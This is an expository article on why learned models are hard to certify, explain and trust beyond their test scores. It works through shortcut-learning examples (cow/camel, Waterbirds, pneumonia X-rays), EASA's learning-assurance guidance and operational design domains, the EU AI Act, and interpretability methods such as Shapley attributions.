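# Certifiability, explainability and generalisation in machine learning

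## Learned models and the limits of a test score

Engineers, regulators and researchers look for certifiability, explainability and generalisation in machine-learning systems. A system is certifiable if someone can state, with evidence, how it will behave, under which conditions and with what confidence. It is explainable if a person can find out how or why it produces its outputs. It generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not used to build it.

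Certifiability, explainability and generalisation are all hard to achieve in a learned model. A programmer writes an ordinary program to meet written requirements, and an inspector can trace each part of the code back to the requirement it serves. A learned model is a function whose numerical parameters come from fitting examples. An inspector can't trace each parameter to a requirement because nobody wrote it to meet one, so the main evidence that the model works is usually its score on a test.

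### Fitting and testing

Suppose a developer wants a model that labels photographs "cow" or "camel". The developer collects photographs, labels each one correctly, and chooses a general formula that turns an image's pixels into a label. The formula contains parameters, which are numbers to be set during fitting. A toy model has two or three of them, and a large neural network has billions. A loss function measures how far the formula's output is from the correct label for a given example. The parameters are usually fitted by gradient descent, which calculates whether to raise or lower each one slightly to reduce the average loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

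This procedure lowers the average loss on the examples at hand. The developer wants a slightly different quantity to be small, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) writes as the expected loss under P. P is the training distribution, meaning the source of the examples together with their probabilities. For the animal photographs, P reflects everything that determined which pictures entered the collection, such as the farms the photographer visited, the season and the camera.

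A low average loss on the training examples does not show that a model will work on new ones. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label would have zero loss but would be useless on a new photograph. Developers therefore hold some examples back from training. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual three-way split: a training set for fitting the parameters, a tuning or "validation" set for guiding choices such as when to stop training, and a test set used only to measure the result.

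The error rate of a model f under P, written L(f, P), is the probability that f gives the wrong label to an example from P. If f mislabels 40 of 2,000 test images, the estimate of L(f, P) is 2%. This estimate is sound provided that the test examples had no influence on the fitting and come from P. Researchers break the first condition by accident more often than one might expect. A September 2026 review, *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, describes a "doppelgänger problem", in which the score rises only because test items are near-copies of training items.

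The second condition holds by construction when a developer shuffles one collection and splits it at random, but the test score then estimates only L(f, P), the error rate on inputs from P. When the model is used on inputs from another source Q, the error rate that matters is L(f, Q). The change from P to Q is a distribution shift, and inputs from Q are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Generalisation means performing well on inputs not seen in training. It is in-distribution when the new inputs come from P and OOD when they come from elsewhere. A shift may change only the proportions of different inputs, as when a rare kind of image becomes common, or it may introduce images that P never produces. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, observe that the assumption of a single unchanging source rarely holds in real use.

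### Two rules with the same score

Suppose the developer has 12,000 photographs, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Every photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One possible rule is to label a photograph "cow" when the animal is shaped like a cow, and another is to label it "cow" when the background is grass. Both rules are right on every training and test image.

If someone swaps the backgrounds in half of the test images, so that 500 cows stand on sand and 500 camels on grass, the shape rule still scores 100%. The background rule gets every swapped image wrong and falls to 50%, the score expected from tossing a coin. In general, if a share s of the images has the wrong background, the background rule scores 1 − s and the shape rule is unaffected. A larger test set from the original source would not have separated the two rules, because they agree on every photograph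 of a cow on grass or a camel on sand.

The background here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos and colleagues use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue. An ordinary test reveals overfitting, which is how the lookup table fails, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut. Whether something is a shortcut also depends on what somebody wants the model to do. Someone sorting photographs by landscape would want it to use the background and ignore the animals.

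The rule that fitting produces depends on the choice of formula as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues tried a similar case on a small neural network, using images of stars and moons in which the object's position always matched its type. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have separated the training images. The network relied on position, and its accuracy dropped to chance once position no longer matched type. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every place in the image, could not have relied on position in that way.

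The deciding detail can be very small, as a calculation with linear models shows. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies these models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. In this example, a cow's shape is coded as +1 and a camel's as −1, while grass is coded as +B and sand as −B, where B is how strongly the background registers in the input. The model classifies the animal as a cow if the weighted sum is positive. When shape and background always agree, every training example pushes the shape and background weights in the same direction, in the ratio 1 to B. If the weights start at zero, they keep that ratio however long training lasts.

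On a swapped image, the shape then contributes 1 unit towards the right answer and the background contributes B × B units towards the wrong one. The model therefore gets every swapped image wrong when B = 2 and every one right when B = ½. Both versions score 100% in training and on the ordinary test, and they differ only in the scale of the background input.

A few exceptions in the training data do not stop a model from relying on the background. If the background matches the label in a share p of the images, the first steps of training give it a weight proportional to 2p − 1. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, even where unlimited training would remove this reliance, it fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Practical training runs therefore end long before the reliance is gone.

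The photographs of cows and camels are invented, but Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, has nearly the same design. Sagawa and colleagues built it by pasting pictures of water birds and land birds onto scenes of water or land. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background in the training data, but only half do in the test data. A model that classified birds by background alone would therefore score 95% on images with the same mix as the training data and 50% on the test images.

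Sagawa and colleagues fitted a standard image network to this data and measured 97.3% average accuracy, with the groups weighted as in training. That is only 2.3 percentage points above the 95% that a model could reach using the background alone. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, accuracy was 60.0%.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) removed the 240 exceptions from the training set, almost exactly reproducing the invented example. Standard training then reached 68.4% accuracy on the test images overall and 33.4% on the worst group. Using the background alone would have scored 50% and 0%, so the network was using some mixture of bird and background. Using generic image distortions more heavily in training, a common remedy for poor generalisation, lowered worst-group accuracy to 15.9%, although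 accuracy on the validation images stayed about the same.

Roder and Schweighofer's own remedy is to cut out the birds and paste them onto randomly chosen backgrounds before training. This brought overall accuracy to 95.1% and accuracy on the worst group to about 92%. It required marking the bird by hand in only 287 images, which took a little over four hours. But someone had to know that the background was the problem, and they warn against assuming that the repaired model is robust to any other kind of change.

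### From the example to an approval

Whoever has to approve the cow-and-camel classifier wants to know what evidence could certify that it follows the shape rule, or at least that its error rate will stay low when the backgrounds change. A certificate would have to specify the range of images it covers and the assumptions it rests on, and a test score alone doesn't include that information.

The approver also needs a way to find out which rule the fitting produced. The linear model's two weights can be read directly, but a deep network has millions of parameters, none of them labelled "background". Swapping the backgrounds works only if somebody suspects them. A test on data from a different source depends less on a good guess, but it can also fail. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays owed most of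 their performance to shortcuts, and warns that the same shortcuts can be present in the outside data and raise the score there too. Another option is to search the data instead of the model, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for auditing medical datasets in this way.

In the toy case, knowing the rule would make the certificate easier to get. If the model ignores the background and only the backgrounds change, then L(f, Q) equals L(f, P), so the old test score still applies. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) hope for something similar on a much larger scale. In *Explainable AI*, they argue that explanations can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features, that a model that does is more likely to work in unseen conditions, and that certification could therefore move from "trust by performance" to "trust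 by understanding". They also concede that explanations can be illusory and need validation. The toy case avoids this difficulty because its explanation is complete and certainly correct.

The best-documented cases come from medicine. Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is chance. The network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new scans from those sources and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH scans.

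To check that the model was using the hospital as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues resampled the data. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on data from those hospitals rose above that of a balanced sample, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score of 0.815 is imprecise. Models trained on one hospital alone did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, so a shift does not always do harm. A doctor in a new hospital cannot tell from the original test score whether the shift there will be harmful.

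A later analysis of more than 8,000 samples from cancer patients found much the same thing, as the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reported in March 2026. Models that predict molecular markers from microscope images often relied on other features that tend to accompany the marker, and their accuracy fell substantially within groups of patients who shared those features. For some tasks the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for predictions based on the tumour grade that a pathologist already records.

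The established practice in aviation is to test each component on the ground and the whole aircraft in flight, and Vinuesa and colleagues point out that investigators can usually trace a failure to its cause. This approach is poorly suited to learned components. A network that finds the runway in a camera image might score perfectly on held-out pictures of clear-weather approaches while relying on the contrast between dry tarmac and grass. It would then fail on the first wet runway, just as a classifier that relies on desert backgrounds fails on a camel on grass, and engineers could not have predicted the failure from the test results.

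It is often unclear whether an input is out-of-distribution for a general-purpose model, because nobody can write down the training distribution of a model fitted to a large part of the web, and users give it inputs of every kind. Roder and Schweighofer tried three such models on Waterbirds without further training. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 60.0%, and SAM3, which outlines named objects, scored 64.1%, both below the network trained only on matching backgrounds. Qwen3-VL, a language model that also takes images, scored 86.5% when instructed to ignore the background and did much worse without that instruction. But CLIP scored between 91.9% and 97.0% on a benchmark of dog breeds in changing scenery. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this task was close to in-distribution for CLIP because dogs are so common in web data, and that the benchmark lacks the strong link between animal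 and background found in Waterbirds.

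## What certifying a learned model requires

A certificate is a claim about a model, together with the domain it covers, the level of confidence, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for it. For the cow-and-camel classifier that mislabelled 40 of 2,000 test images, the claim could be that its error rate L(f, P) is below 2.7%, and the domain would be photographs from the source P. A standard binomial calculation gives at least 95% confidence in that claim, assuming that the 2,000 images were independent draws from P, were correctly labelled by people and did not influence the fitting. The evidence is the count of 40 errors.

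A claim that omits one of these parts is easy to misread. If the domain is missing, a farmer on another continent may think the 2.7% figure is guaranteed for local cows.

Certificates differ most in the kind of evidence behind them. A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated set, and its guarantee is not probabilistic. It might show, for example, that brightening or darkening a given photograph by up to 5% never changes the label the model gives it. Researchers have proved properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise on avoiding mid-air collisions. But a proof needs a precise specification, and nobody can specify in terms of pixels which images show a cow.

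A statistical bound, such as the 2.7% above, applies to an average over a distribution. It allows failures and does not identify where they occur. If calves at dusk make up 1% of the photographs from P, the classifier could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the bound.

When an authority approves a development process, it certifies that the developers collected the data as planned, kept the test images separate from the training data and investigated the errors they found. Confidence in the product then comes from experience with earlier products built in the same way, and is rarely expressed as a number.

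Monitoring supplies evidence after the model has gone into use. A monitor compares inputs or outputs with expected ranges and alerts a person, or switches to a backup, when they fall outside those ranges. The claim being certified is then that either the model is operating within its approved domain or somebody gets a warning. This assurance is weak if the monitor can't recognise an unfamiliar input or the warning comes too late to act on.

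### How ordinary aviation software gets approved

Aviation authorities have relied mainly on the development process when certifying software. Engineers normally follow the industry standard DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), and the software's level depends on what would happen if it failed. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E covers failures that don't affect safety. The authority expects more evidence for software whose failure would be more severe.

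Engineers then break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each system, for its software and finally for small pieces of code. They record the links between these levels in both directions so that they can find required functions that are missing, as well as code that no requirement calls for and that may do something nobody wanted.

Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code they exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

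Suppose the engines may reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has pulled a lever or an automatic system has requested it. Three conditions give eight combinations, but four tests are enough. In the first test, the aircraft is on the ground, the pilot has pulled the lever and the automatic system has made no request, so thrust must reverse. The second test changes only the first condition, putting the aircraft in the air, and thrust must not reverse. The third keeps the aircraft on the ground but releases the lever, and again thrust must not reverse. The fourth adds a request from the automatic system to the third, and thrust must reverse. If tests like these leave some code unexercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

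Statement coverage and requirements tracing are of little use for a neural network. The program that runs one consists largely of loops that multiply and add, and processing a single photograph can execute nearly all of it. Testers could therefore reach full statement coverage and learn almost nothing about what the network will do with the next photograph. Tracing doesn't help either, because the requirement "find the runway" leads to all the weights.

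The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states on its machine-learning *Technical Discipline* page that assuring machine-learning systems can't rely on traditional design assurance. In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and that this behaviour is inseparable from the data and the learning process.

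### Learning assurance

EASA's alternative is a 283-page concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued as Issue 02 in March 2024. It is guidance, not law, and sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Its central concept is learning assurance, EASA's term for planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

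Issue 02 covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that can act under a person's full oversight (Level 2). The model must also be frozen at the time of approval. EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service, because the model in use would no longer be the one it approved.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code going down the left arm and the tests at each level going up the right. EASA uses a W instead because the applicant has to verify a learned model twice, first as trained and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware.

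A runway-finding network, like the visual landing guidance system that EASA and the company Daedalean used as a test case, would go through the W-shaped development process roughly as follows. The applicant first specifies what the component must achieve and in which conditions, then derives the data requirements from this. These cover the origin and accuracy of the images, how people annotate them, and how completely they represent the intended use.

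The applicant then collects and labels the images and divides them into training, validation and test sets. The test set must not share any data points with the other two. Before training begins, the applicant records the network, learning algorithm and loss function, the method for setting the initial weights, and the performance expected on each set.

The first round of verification follows training. The applicant measures the model's performance on the test set and tests it with disturbances such as sensor noise, snow and fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and inputs designed to fool the network. The applicant also has to analyse whether small changes in the training data or the random starting weights would have produced a very different model. EASA warns that if the team changes the data or the settings in response to the results, the old test set may no longer be valid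 and the team may need a new one, because the results have influenced the fitting.

The second half of the W begins with converting the trained model to run on the onboard computer. That computer may use less precise arithmetic than the machines that trained the network, and a small change in the numbers could alter an output. The applicant therefore identifies every transformation and repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model. EASA expects existing software guidance to cover most of the code that runs the network. The last steps are to check that the verification was complete and to test the component inside the full system.

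### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which a learned component is approved to work, and it serves as the domain in a certificate. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system, which covers conditions such as geography and weather. The ODD refines this description for the learned component and adds parameters relevant to its sensors, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or blur from vibration.

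Each parameter of the operational design domain (ODD) has a range, and one range can depend on another. A runway finder might work from five kilometres in clear air but only from one kilometre in haze. The ODD can also be narrower than the system's domain if the network performs too poorly in some conditions, and something else then has to handle those conditions.

The applicant can use the ODD to check the data before training. In one method EASA describes, the applicant divides the range of every parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into a grid of multidimensional boxes, and then counts the data points in each box. For Waterbirds without its 240 exceptions, a grid of bird type against background would have four boxes, two of them empty, so the problem would be obvious from the grid.

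The grid soon becomes unmanageable as parameters are added. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give ten billion boxes, and no applicant will collect an image for every one. To check the trained model's performance, EASA instead asks applicants to cover every combination of intervals for each pair of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 4,500 combinations, and each image covers 45 of them. That is feasible, but the tests can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a wet runway, a low sun and a dirty lens.

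A cue that nobody has listed as a parameter is harder to deal with. If the applicant for the runway finder left out tarmac wetness, the test images could cover every pair in the ODD and all show dry runways. EASA acknowledges this difficulty for images and notes that codifying every possible background is impossible. It suggests statistical methods that compare whole data sets without relying on named parameters. These methods can show that two data sets differ, but a data set in which every runway is dry will match a test set drawn from the same flights.

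An approval is also tied to its ODD. In EASA's example, a function approved for one airport may need a new approval for another. The applicant then has to review the ODD's boundaries and collect data to address the differences. A similar rule for hospitals would have required someone to test the pneumonia networks on Indiana scans before doctors there used them.

EASA lets applicants who start from another company's trained model rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives, including the one on generalisation. If the documentation is insufficient, those objectives apply in full. The supplier of a general-purpose model would struggle to produce sufficient documentation, because nobody can write down the model's training distribution.

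### Bounds, explanations and monitors

Two of the objectives concern generalisation directly. Under LM-04 the applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA defines the generalisation gap G as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. The applicant chooses a tolerance ε for the gap and a probability δ of exceeding it, and then has to show that

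P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where the probability is taken over all the training sets of a given size that the applicant could have drawn. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, fewer than one training set in a thousand would produce a model whose gap reaches a full percentage point.

Under LM-14, the applicant then checks the promised bound against the test set and records the evidence. EASA concedes that the bounds for large networks are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. It points to bounds from a large separate test set as an interim solution. The European research project MLEAP has looked for better methods.

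The formula assumes that the inputs in operation come from the same source as the training data, so it bounds L(f, P) and not L(f, Q). LM-14 can't test that assumption, because the test images also come from P. Within EASA's scheme, the assumption depends on the ODD, on checks that the data represent the ODD, and on monitoring in flight.

The concept paper's objectives on explanation and monitoring are numbered EXP-03 to EXP-08. Under EXP-03, the applicant identifies and documents explanation methods that meet the needs of engineers, authorities and accident investigators. Those needs include detecting leftover bias in the model and showing that the model has no unintended behaviour. Possible methods include pictures of what individual filters in the network respond to, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output. EASA gives these methods as examples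 and does not specify what an explanation must show to count as evidence.

The group's remaining objectives require onboard monitoring and recording. Under EXP-04, the system must indicate the level of confidence in each output, using measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. EXP-05 requires a monitor to check whether the inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution. The distribution matters because the inputs from a month of wet runways could all fall within the permitted range and still be very different from the training data. EXP-06 covers the outputs in the same way, EXP-07 covers the level of confidence, and EXP-08 requires the system to record the monitors' results. How well such monitors recognise unfamiliar inputs is a separate question, and a monitor that checks only the listed parameters will miss changes in any parameter the list omits.

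EASA also regards learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls impractical otherwise. Vinuesa and colleagues hoped for something closer to the reverse. Under EASA's concept paper, an explanation can support the case for a model but does not exempt the applicant from the tests.

### The most critical uses

EASA states in Issue 02 that it will initially offer this route only to applications whose learned components contain no items at development assurance levels A or B, or at the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept nothing above level D on board. These limits would almost certainly exclude a network that a crew depended on to land in fog, but might allow one that offered advice in clear weather.

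EASA attributes this limit to its lack of operational experience with its own guidance and to the fact that, for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels, there is no agreed way yet to demonstrate compliance. For unsupervised learning, it gives the generalisation bounds of LM-04 as an example. Designers can normally work around such limits by giving an item a lower level if an independent item backs it up, but EASA does not allow this inside the learned component. It says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows.

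If parts of a permitted model stay opaque, the applicant may have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. EASA calls this safety risk mitigation and includes it because it doubts that anyone can always open the "black box" far enough to satisfy every objective.

### From guidance to rules

EASA started turning this guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, responding to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA intends them to support the use of AI in the aviation domains that the Act identifies and, later, in others. The draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems.

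Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, or "advanced automation", where the person responsible may be at a remote site or not involved at all, although the rules for systems under human supervision are still in draft.

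### The FAA, the industry standard and the AI Act

The FAA has published principles but nothing as detailed as EASA's list of objectives. Its main document, the July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. A system that keeps adapting may degrade and weaken its original safety profile, according to the roadmap as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. EASA made the same distinction when it insisted on frozen models.

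According to Airways Magazine, the roadmap's other principles include working within the existing safety framework and introducing AI gradually, so that assurance methods can develop with real-world experience. The FAA also holds the designer responsible for meeting requirements, and advises against describing AI as if it were a person. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository on work done between 2021 and 2024, evaluates current verification methods and notes that it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

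Both authorities usually leave the details of compliance to industry standards such as DO-178C. The counterpart for machine learning is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. Their working group was still drafting it when Issue 02 appeared in March 2024, and EASA said it would complete its own account of acceptable methods as such standards progressed. Under the concept paper, the data must be complete and representative, but an applicant needs a standard, or a negotiation with EASA, to know how complete the data must be.

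The EU AI Act applies far beyond aviation. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. Article 13 requires them to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that state the accuracy found in testing and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Of the five parts of a certificate, these articles cover the claim and part of the domain. Neither article requires a stated level of statistical confidence or sets a figure for accuracy.

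These duties do not apply yet because an amending law of July 2026, often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as a main reason for the delay. The standards matter because a provider that follows a published one is presumed to comply with the law.

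Articles 13 and 15 of the Act apply to manufacturers of aircraft systems only indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the July amendment extended this duty to seven further articles of the aviation regulation and left the existing aviation authorities and their procedures in place. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the duty among the provisions in force from 27 July 2026. NPA 2025-07 therefore turns the general wording of Articles 13 and 15 into something an aviation engineer can test.

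The same amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to systems that their provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as assisting users or optimising performance, even inside a regulated product. On that reading, an advisory tool in a cockpit could fall outside the definition, although its failure might badly mislead a pilot who had come to rely on it.

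### Whether a good process shows a safe product

An old objection to this style of regulation is that a careful process can produce a dangerous product. Conventional software partly answers the objection because an inspector can trace the requirements into the code itself, but with a learned model the inspector can trace them only as far as the data.

A team could train a network on Waterbirds, record where every picture came from, keep the test set separate and document the training properly, and the model would still rely partly on the background. These steps would reveal the fault only if somebody had listed the background as a parameter.

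Regulators reply in part that learning assurance requires the applicant to measure the trained model's performance, stability and robustness, as well as complete paperwork. EASA requires the applicant to feed the measured performance back into the system's safety assessment. It also wants more evidence as the risk and the reliance on the system increase.

Authorities look at how software is developed partly because direct evidence of its safety is often impractical to collect. Aviation's usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence by testing alone, an applicant would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Any significant change to the software would restart the count.

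This explains why authorities ask for process evidence, but it does not show that learning assurance provides the safety they want. DO-178C and its predecessors have been used for decades, and learning assurance has no comparable record. EASA cites this lack of experience as its reason for excluding levels A and B. Where a failure would do less harm, regulators are willing to gain that experience in service, with monitors and human oversight to limit the damage.

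That experience will build up slowly compared with what the highest levels demand. Ten million flight hours without a serious failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of such failures is below about one in 3.3 million hours. That limit is still 300 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure, and it would apply only to the same model flown in the same mix of conditions.

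## Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Someone who asks for an "explainable" model may want access to its details, a model simple enough to follow, or an account of why it gave a particular output. Transparency is access to facts about a model, such as its data, weights, purpose and limits, whether or not anyone understands them. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can work out how a model computes its outputs. An explanation is a statement, meant for a particular audience, of how or why a model produced its outputs. It is faithful if it matches what the model computes.

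If a company publishes all the weights of a neural network, anyone can rerun its calculations. This makes the model highly transparent but no easier to interpret. One layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has 384 filters of 3 × 3 × 256 weights each, or 884,736 numbers. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, observes that a network's definition does in a sense explain every output, but that nobody can understand a decision by going through millions of weights. By contrast, a bank's secret five-question scorecard is easy for its staff to interpret but not transparent to applicants, who never see it.

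A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer, or leaf. A tree with 10,000 leaves has 9,999 tests, but if it is evenly balanced, only about 14 of them apply to any one input. A loan officer with a printout could follow a single application in a few minutes, but would have to read all 9,999 tests to find out whether the tree ever refuses people because of where they live. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a very large number of simple rules also makes it impossible for a person to work out the answer by thought alone.

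An explanation can also be fluent but wrong about how a model made its decision. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier relies on the background, and a second model, trained on zoologists' descriptions, writes captions for its decisions. A caption might read "cow, because of the horns and short neck", which describes the animal correctly even though the classifier didn't use those features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a real system built this way, in which one model played a game and another learned to imitate human players' explanations of their moves. Lipton also points out that people do something similar when they attribute an admissions decision to "leadership" or "originality" but the real reason is discrimination.

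### Three ways to understand a model

Lipton distinguishes understanding how a model works from "post-hoc" explanation, which draws useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Lipton calls the first "transparency", but by the definitions above it is interpretability. It takes three forms.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, we can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but we have no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

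A widely used taxonomy, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), treats every simulatable model as decomposable too. That depends on whether simulating a model requires understanding its inputs or only following its steps. If a bank replaces its column names with codes, a clerk can still apply a decision tree with three tests such as "V14 is above 0.3" without knowing what the codes mean. A linear model with a thousand familiar inputs has the reverse problem, since each weight makes sense but nobody can compute the sum in their head.

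A model's weights can mislead even when they are easy to read. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. The weight correctly describes how the model calculates risk, but a reader could easily mistake it for a fact about vaccines.

These distinctions are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its candidate models by the same three forms and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them.

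### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable and relevant information", at an appropriate level of detail, on how a system produces its results. The information needed depends on the audience. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need a deep view of the design. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff need information that helps them use the system, and EASA adds that they must receive it at an appropriate time.

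An investigator might spend weeks studying which parts of an image affected one output of a runway finder. A pilot on final approach has only a few seconds, and might just need a warning that haze has made the estimate unreliable. EASA expects designers to balance the detail of an explanation against the mental effort needed to absorb it. It also notes that a good explanation may reduce trust, for example by revealing a malfunction.

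Under Issue 02, the simplest aids, such as an improved display of nearby traffic, need no new kind of explanation. An assistant that recommends a diversion airport does need one, because the crew must judge the recommendation.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and social science to argue that answers to "why" questions should be contrastive, selective and interactive. A person who asks why the classifier chose "cow" usually wants to know why it did not choose "camel", and may have a further question after hearing the answer. An explanation can meet these demands for every listener and still be wrong, because its faithfulness depends only on the model.

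Cima and colleagues go further and count learning assurance as an explanation of the system, because the data, the development process and the mathematics of generalisation together show why the model should perform well. They consider this a stronger explanation than any available for complex human decisions. But it only explains why to expect a low error rate on familiar inputs, and does not identify the rule the network learned.

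### Models simple enough to follow

A small linear model or a short decision tree can serve as its own explanation. Cima and colleagues give the example of a linear model with fewer than ten variables, each with an explicit meaning. Such an explanation is automatically faithful, provided that the model shown is the one in use.

That condition fails when somebody fits a simple model to imitate a complex one. If a short decision tree agrees with a neural network on 95% of inputs, it misdescribes the network on the other 5%. Even where the two agree, they may reach the same answer for different reasons, as the shape rule and the background rule did on the original photographs.

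### Attributions and the Shapley value

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its share in an output. One popular method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. The features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

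φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where |S| is the number of features in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, it is the average change in the output when feature i becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known.

Suppose a model with two features gives photographs the following "cow" scores:

| | Sand | Grass |
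|---|---|---|
| Camel shape | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cow shape | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The photograph being explained shows a cow on grass, and the baseline, which supplies the values of unknown features, is a camel on sand. If the shape is revealed first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.4, a gain of 0.3. If it is revealed after the background, it raises the score from 0.3 to 1.0, a gain of 0.7. The Shapley value of shape is the average of these gains, 0.5. The background adds 0.2 when it is revealed first and 0.6 when it is revealed second, so its value is 0.4. The two values sum to 0.9, the full difference in score between the photograph and the baseline.

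The result depends heavily on how the analyst fills in unknown features. For example, a model might ignore shape and score grass 1 and sand 0. Half the training photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand, so the average score is ½. One version of the method averages over the training photographs that match the known features. Every photograph with a cow shape has grass, so knowing the shape alone raises the expected score to 1, just as knowing the background does. Each feature then gets a value of ¼, although the model never uses the shape. If the analyst instead draws the unknown feature independently of the known one, shape gets 0 and background gets ½.

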